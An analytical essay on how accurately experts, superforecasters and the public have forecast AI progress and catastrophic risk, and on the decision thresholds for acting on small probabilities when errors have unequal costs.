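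### Expecting too little of machines

People who are pessimistic about what AI will be able to do are often optimistic about its risks, because they don't expect it to become capable enough to be dangerous. Someone who is sure that no machine will do scientific research this century, for example, has no reason to fear the dangers of a machine that excels at it.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, described this kind of pessimism in a 2012 blog post, *Overconfident Pessimism*. He had noticed that computer scientists would agree with him that the future is very hard to predict, and then say confidently that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. But someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is should allow that it could be solved sooner as well as later. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty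 years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Muehlhauser thinks Wright couldn't see a solution and mistook his ignorance for evidence that flight was far off.

A reader asked how Muehlhauser could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. He agreed, and withdrew the charge against the scientists he had talked to because he didn't know how their other predictions had turned out. Another reader thought he had cherry-picked his examples, and a third pointed out that we still don't have economical flying cars. The post explains how people could be overconfident in pessimistic predictions, but we need forecasts recorded in advance to see how often they are.

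### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of forecasts about catastrophe comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about near-term politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages and explained their reasoning, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

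Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI catastrophe and extinction in a post written with the Institute. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
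| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Only about 30 people gave the AI experts' figures.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. These lower estimates may not mean that better judges are less worried, because someone can be good at predicting other people's opinions without knowing whether AI is dangerous. Superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

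(The Institute later blurred this distinction itself. It had asked a panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and then reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress. A reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the Institute corrected its report after critics objected.)

Low expectations of AI explain part of the gap between the two groups. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would arrive by 2070. AGI here means AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the economy as much. Superforecasters then raised their median forecast for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) Even when they assumed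 AGI, superforecasters gave half the risk that the experts had given without that assumption.

The rest of the disagreement is about what such AI would do. Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Faster progress than the sceptics expected doesn't refute these arguments, but it leaves less time to prepare a defence.

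### What AI could do, and how soon

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the actual results of four tests of AI.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
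| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In each case AI did better than most forecasters had expected. The four results aren't independent, since a general improvement in language models could produce all of them, so it is safer to count them as one big surprise than as four. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

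The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had expected 0.32 and 0.60 million. So participants don't seem to have been pessimistic about new technology in general.

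The Institute found that people who did well on the 38 questions gave about the same estimates of long-term risk as people who did badly. This counts against giving superforecasters' low estimates of extinction less weight because of their errors on those questions, and equally against trusting those estimates because of their good record elsewhere. However, the accuracy scores covered climate and weapons as well as AI, so they don't show whether people who judged AI progress correctly were more worried about it.

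Forecasters made the same mistake in a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

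A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole error, because forecasters have underestimated progress on many other measures.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews some forecasts that proved too low. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics said he had fallen for company hype. He now thinks his forecasts were too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of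 $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest forecasting error may be in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians could take several years to validate it, so it is too early to say the forecast was wrong by 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

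Superforecasters haven't always predicted the slowest AI progress. When asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters also expected faster AI progress in forecasting than the other groups did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes an Institute summary in which they expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, by 2028, though Good Judgment objects that the summary doesn't match the full report. The Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

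### Forecasts that ran too fast

Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, and only slightly. Anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done quite well. The delays were small because the forecasts covered short periods. If leaders were wrong by the same factor about something they expected in ten years, it could arrive twenty years late.

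AI 2027, the scenario that Scott Alexander helped to write, also described events moving somewhat faster than they have. Todd cites its authors' assessment that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. If every later step slipped in proportion, the killing that the scenario puts in mid-2030 would come between early 2031 and late 2032. That delay would be modest, and some delay was to be expected because the authors' median dates were later than the scenario's.

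AI 2027 underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. At least for the technology, this record fits badly with Casey Mock's claim that such forecasts have nearly always been wrong.

Most of the forecasts Todd chose to score are about test results and revenue, which are easy to check. The pattern is different for the wider economy, where most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says it hasn't had one.

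### From a test to an epidemic

We can compare forecasts of capability and harm most closely in biology, where people fear that AI will help someone make a dangerous virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about problems with laboratory experiments.

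Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts meant what they had said, many of them should then have raised their estimates towards 1.5%.

Later that year, the Institute surveyed another group, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Its median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition now also covered any outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage. Because the samples were different, the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the first group may have exaggerated how much a test result would worry them, or the second may have given the result too little weight.

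The second group also predicted the outcome of an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. They assigned 76 people at random to use the internet without AI, and let the other 77 also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. The table compares the forecasts of how many would complete the three core tasks with the results. The forecasts are medians from Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

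| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed. Their median forecast of 27% implied about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI, but only four succeeded. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts.

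It is less clear that the forecasters were wrong about how much AI helps. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The trial found no significant advantage, but only nine people finished, so the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and can't rule out the help they predicted. People with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues ran an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

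One obstacle was the models' advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the models and found that this advice was frequently incorrect, whereas models from 2026 are more accurate. The trial may therefore be weak evidence of what a novice could do now. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the forecasters are underestimating progress again, these figures are too low.

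In biology, experts expected AI to pass a written test years later than it did, but they greatly overestimated what beginners with AI would achieve in the laboratory trial. Raising the trial forecasts to correct for the first error would have made them less accurate.

The trial also measured a skill, and causing an epidemic would take more than that skill. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. We can't yet score any of these estimates.

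### Warnings of harm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam on a large scale. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's delay in fully releasing GPT-2 is often described as a false alarm. The model did little apparent harm after the full release, which is good evidence that it wasn't very dangerous, just as the lack of an epidemic among unvaccinated Americans in 1976 is good evidence that the swine flu threat was small. But OpenAI hadn't predicted a disaster, since it gave no probability and delayed the release for nine months because it was unsure of the danger.

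Checking the tournament's forecasts for 2030 will give us almost no evidence about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are right. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by then, and AI experts gave it 0.02%. If humanity is still here at the end of 2030, someone who now thinks the two groups equally likely to be right should become 50.005% confident in the superforecasters. The forecasts for 2100 differ by more, but both groups still expect humanity to survive, so we can't rely on the outcome to show which group is right.

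### Experts and the public

People who work on AI think better of it than the public does. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. (The researchers came from 92 countries, so the comparison is rough.)

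The public and researchers agreed more about AI's harms than about its benefits. Both groups ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest among the harms. But 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

Only 3% of the researchers named an existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention such risks get. This is a fair point about priorities, but the researchers weren't asked how likely any risk was. A researcher who gave extinction a 3% chance, as the median AI expert in the tournament did, might well worry more about misinformation, which is already visible. Another 4% named keeping AI under human control, which some may have connected with catastrophe.

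*Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a German study in which Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate the likelihood, risk and benefit of a selection from 71 things that AI might do within ten years. The experts thought these more likely on average, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. However, the public thought the most frightening ones, such as humans losing control, were likely, while the experts thought them highly unlikely. The researchers collected the answers in early 2023, amid the excitement over ChatGPT, and people judged each item quickly, so their answers may reflect feelings as much as forecasts.

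American surveys by the Pew Research Center, covering more than 5,000 adults and about 1,000 experts, show a similar divide. Pew's Eileen Yam discussed the results in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Of the public, 56% were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Both groups could be judging the same future sensibly if experts have safer jobs or expect to profit from AI. The public's answers may also reflect people's general tendency to be gloomier about society than about themselves.

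The public worries more about AI than experts do, but this doesn't show that the public is too pessimistic. Experts know more about how AI works, but people who think AI will do good are more likely to go into the field, and their careers depend on it. Experts also don't always know how other people live. Nearly 80% of the experts Pew surveyed thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, and only 27% of the public agreed. The experts may be right, since people don't always notice when they are using AI, or the experts may be assuming that everyone uses it as often as they do.

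The public can't serve as the standard either. Its median date for the eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts'. People who expect less of AI also don't always see less danger in it. In the tournament, the experts who expected faster progress gave higher risks, but in these surveys the public expects slower progress than the experts do and is more worried. Many of the public's fears, such as losing jobs or being deceived by fake videos, don't require AI to become much more capable than it already is.

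## Choosing a default correction when errors have unequal costs

Neither experts nor the public can serve as the standard for judging forecasts about AI, so a reader may want to adjust any forecast for the way people usually err. She should raise their estimates of the risk if people deny danger, and lower them if people enjoy predictions of doom. She could also make no general correction and judge each estimate on its merits.

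### The case for each correction

Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He compares this to flood control. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The floods that still come are then destructive enough to raise the average yearly damage.

He adds that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Extinction could happen in many ways, so people may underestimate the total risk. But the same research found that people overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance, the chance of all seven is only 48%. An argument that AI will kill everyone usually has several steps, so people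 could overestimate the risk from AI for this reason.

Critch's excerpt, *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, is mostly about the people who build AI. He chose biases that had held up in replications. Developers may overrate their control over a system, stick with a failing design because they have invested so much in it, or come to trust a system just because they see it every day. He also thinks optimism bias applies, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too. The evidence for optimism bias comes mostly from people comparing their own risks with other people's, so this is the weakest part of his case. His suggestion that developers may think their own system safer than other AI systems fits that evidence better.

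The case for lowering estimates relies more on history. In *America's worst public intellectual, RIP* (2026), the pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis recalls that Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times. He asks readers to imagine its current host interviewing Yudkowsky once or twice a year for a decade, in front of 10 to 15 million viewers. The comparison is a fair warning about how alarm can spread, but it doesn't measure how much people exaggerate the risk from AI.

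*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence against making a general correction. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly disagreed about what causes what and about what will happen. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can help answer those questions, whereas a general correction would change both men's estimates without answering either one. But the study covers only what guests said, so bias could still have influenced which forecasts they believed.

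Yudkowsky warns against arguing from an opponent's psychology. He says that any true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will look like the product of at least one known bias, and that the probability of an asteroid strike cannot be worked out from psychology. He also noted in 2008 that nobody had yet done experiments specifically on how people think about existential risks.

### How a correction would work

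Suppose past estimates of some kind of risk gave odds three times too high. A stated 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Dividing by three gives 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. If past estimates were three times too low, the corrected odds would be 3 to 9, or 25%.

| Stated probability | Corrected, if estimates run three times too high | Corrected, if estimates run three times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
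| 10% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% |

Using odds avoids impossible answers, such as the 150% we would get by tripling a probability of 50%.

To justify a factor like this, someone would have to show that:

- researchers have measured the bias against a known standard
- it affects this kind of judgment, the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe
- it affects the kind of people who made the forecast
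- the forecasters have not already corrected for it

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a forecaster first guesses 3.6%, but she knows about optimism bias, so she triples her odds and reports 10%. If a reader then triples the odds again, he gets 25%, and together they have multiplied her original odds by nine.

Few results, if any, meet all four conditions. The updating experiments found a bias in people's estimates of their own misfortunes, but the bias didn't hold up for risks to the population. Lists of failed warnings count alarms rather than probabilities. AI forecasts can be checked, but forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how well beginners would do when using it in a laboratory.

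Yudkowsky comes closest to publishing a correction factor. When an expert says "a million to one" without good data or a precise model, he thinks the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he says this isn't an exact conversion. He cites a follow-up to the study of causes of death, in which people gave the odds that their answers were right. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time.

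In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was one in a million. Yudkowsky's conversion would raise it to nearly 5%, about 240 times the AI experts' estimate. Mistakes people made about causes of death would be a strange reason to revise a forecast about AI that much. The conversion also corrects for overconfidence in either direction, so it would lower million-to-one odds in favour of AI killing everyone to about 95%.

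A reader who makes no general correction for optimism or pessimism may still need to adjust individual estimates. Suppose she thinks the odds implied by a stated 10% are equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. The corrected probability would be either 3.6% or 25%, so she should use the average, about 14%. Similarly, she should lower a stated 90% to about 86%. Her uncertainty about the forecaster moves both numbers toward 50%, whether people generally deny danger or exaggerate it. If the forecaster has already allowed for the chance of being wrong, the reader should leave the estimates unchanged.

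### When to act on a small probability

A person can be cautious without changing their estimate. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real. Let *C* be the net cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act than to do nothing if the threat isn't real. Let *M* be the net cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to do nothing than to act if the threat is real.

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

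*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1% probability of a real threat. At that probability, we should expect 99 false alarms for every real threat, and together they are as bad as one miss.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
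| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive the same threshold and point out that even a modest difference in costs can change behaviour greatly. In the table, the threshold falls by 40 percentage points from the first row to the 9-times row, but by only 9 more from there to the 99-times row.

They illustrate it with the actor George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he thinks it worth approaching a woman if there is at least a 1% chance that she will welcome it, and he knows that 2% of women would. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will slap him. An observer might conclude that he overestimates his appeal, but he knows his chances. In the same way, a person who often takes precautions against unlikely disasters may judge their likelihood accurately.

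Someone who inflates a probability to be on the safe side counts the harm of a missed disaster twice, because the threshold for acting already takes that harm into account. Suppose a woman's threshold for taking some precaution is a 1% chance of disaster, and she thinks the chance is 0.5%. If she triples the odds for safety, she will get about 1.5% and take the precaution, even though her original estimate implies that it isn't worthwhile.

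An inflated probability would also mislead her about other decisions. If a smoke alarm goes off and there is a 2% chance of a fire, she should check the kitchen but not jump out of an upstairs window. An accurate probability lets her use a different threshold for each action. Likewise, testing an AI system before its release sacrifices far less than stopping AI research for decades, so a much smaller probability of disaster justifies it.

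### Smoke detectors and snakes

People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they want it to go off whenever there is a fire. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), applies this *smoke-detector principle* to the body's defences, such as vomiting, pain and panic. Suppose running away uses 300 kilocalories, and a predator's attack would do damage equivalent to losing 300,000. If running away always works, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1%. Running from a noise that only just meets this threshold will be unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000.

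False alarms make up a smaller share of all the animal's flights, because some noises are clearer signs of danger. In another of Nesse's examples, one noise in ten comes from a predator, and a miss is again about 1,000 times as harmful as running away. The animal runs from 91% of harmless noises, and 89% of its flights are false alarms. If the animal were twice as good at telling the noises apart (a *d′* of 4 instead of 2), only 65% of its flights would be false alarms, and it would still miss fewer than one predator in 1,000. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he couldn't at first believe how common false alarms were in his calculations.

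*Error management theory* extends this idea to human judgment in general. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) argues that if one kind of mistake was worse for our ancestors than another over many generations, natural selection should have made us prone to the less serious one. Johnson et al. (2013) give the example that we sometimes mistake a stick for a snake, which is harmless, but rarely mistake a snake for a stick, which can be deadly.

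In Haselton and Nettle's version, there are nine sticks for every snake, and failing to notice a snake can be 50 times as bad as needlessly avoiding a stick. A person should then step back from a shape even if a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to look like that. Because snakes are also rarer, the chance that she is looking at one is then only about 2%.

A person can avoid a possible snake without believing that it is one. McKay and Efferson criticize Haselton and Nettle for treating acting as if something were true as the same as believing it. In McKay and Efferson's example, someone hears an object coming toward her. It is better for her to be ready too early than too late, but an accurate estimate of the arrival time is still best, because she can use it and get ready early anyway. A false belief would help only if something prevented her from having an accurate one, for example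 if accurate reasoning used too much of the brain's energy. Johnson et al. likewise describe biases as the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints. A forecaster who gives other people a probability can state the threshold for action separately, so she has no such reason to inflate the probability.

Error management theory also leaves unclear which way people will err about AI. Haselton and Nettle expect people to be paranoid about outside threats and optimistic about what they can achieve themselves. They cite a finding that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when driving, but not when they are passengers. If most people see AI as an outside threat, while the people building it see it as their own hopeful project, the theory might predict too much fear in the public and too little in the companies, but nobody has tested this.

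The theory is also rather easy to fit to results after the fact. People tend to underestimate their risk of health problems, which looks like the opposite of what the theory predicts for a serious danger. Haselton and Nettle suggest that people are actually optimistic about their own efforts to stay healthy. That may be true, but we would need a firmer prediction from the theory before using it to correct anyone's forecast.

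### What false alarms cost

The action threshold depends on the costs that go into it, and the people who set it may leave out costs that fall on others. McKay and Efferson imagine an airport guard who searches every passenger whose clothes make them look Muslim. He believes that 99% of terrorists and 20% of other passengers dress this way. If ten passengers in a million were terrorists, he would search about 200,000 innocent people to find them. Governments that forced people to be sterilised because they feared overpopulation did far worse harm.

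A defender of low thresholds can reply that these harms belong in *C*. If a planner sets a threshold of 1% and then learns that false alarms do ten times as much harm as he thought, he should raise it to about 9%. This accounts for the size of the harm but not its unfairness, because the formula adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Someone could reasonably refuse to impose certain harms whatever the total.

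People also easily forget false alarms after a disaster. Yudkowsky points out that to prevent the loss of Challenger, NASA would have had to deal with every warning sign that looked as serious as the damaged seals, because it didn't know which one mattered. He also describes an experiment about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge. Participants were told to call the city negligent if it should have seen that the chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% called it negligent, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had happened. Telling another group to avoid hindsight made no difference. After a real disaster, officials may therefore face pressure to set their threshold too low.

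Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore a real warning. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of direct harm, a miss does 99, and each false alarm makes people two percentage points less likely to heed the next warning of a real threat. If such a threat is certain to come, the lost trust adds about 2 units of expected harm. A false alarm then does about 3 units of harm in total, which raises the threshold for issuing a warning from 1% to about 3%.

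The two percentage points are invented, and good evidence for a real figure is scarce. Nesse notes that animals react less to a signal after it has repeatedly proved harmless. But he also says that people who have a panic attack often become more likely to have another, so a false alarm can make someone jumpier. Neither finding is about public warnings. People also lose trust in officials who told them a real danger was nothing to worry about, which adds to the harm of a miss.

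Honest probabilities should help preserve trust. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent threats a 1% chance, there is an 82% chance that none will happen, in which case her listeners will have no reason to think she was wrong. If she says 20% each time to get people to act, and none happens, they will have good reason to doubt her, because there would be only about a 1% chance of that if the 20% figures were right.

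Precautions can also deprive people of benefits. Nesse points out that cities ban parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than one in 100,000. He suggests that a city might be safer if it charged people to park there and gave the money to the fire department. In *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, Critch accepts that overestimating a technology's risks can deprive people of its benefits, but he didn't think this was holding back AI when he wrote the excerpt in 2018.

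Whether a precaution is worth the lost benefits depends heavily on how well it works. Suppose that AI would lead to medicines that save 8 million lives a year, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. If delaying AI for a year were certain to prevent extinction, the delay would be worth it at any probability above 0.1%. But if it had only a 1% chance of preventing extinction, it would save an average of 80 million lives when the threat was real, and cost 8 million lives either way. The threshold would then be 10%. (Someone who also counts future generations would set it lower.)

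### When the stakes are enormous

If a miss does a billion times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of about one in a billion, and almost any frightening story seems to justify action. Nesse calls the smoke-detector principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. However, nobody can tell by judgment alone whether a story has a one-in-a-billion or a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true.

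One reply is that precautions can lead to catastrophes too. If humanity gave up advanced AI, for example, it might be unable to stop a pandemic that AI could have helped to defeat. Let *L* be the loss from extinction, *c* the ordinary cost of a precaution, and *q* the chance that the precaution itself leads to extinction. If the precaution would certainly remove the original threat, it is worth taking when

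*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

As the stakes grow, *c*/*L* shrinks toward zero, but *q* stays the same. If *q* is 0.1%, a story with a lower probability than that can't justify the precaution, however many lives are at stake. The weakness of this reply is that *q* may be just as hard to estimate as *p*.

The main estimates in the AI debate are far larger than one in a billion. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 should support a precaution if a miss would be more than about 262 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% should support it if a miss would be more than nine times as bad. They could therefore agree about an effective precaution with small downsides and still disagree about one with large downsides.
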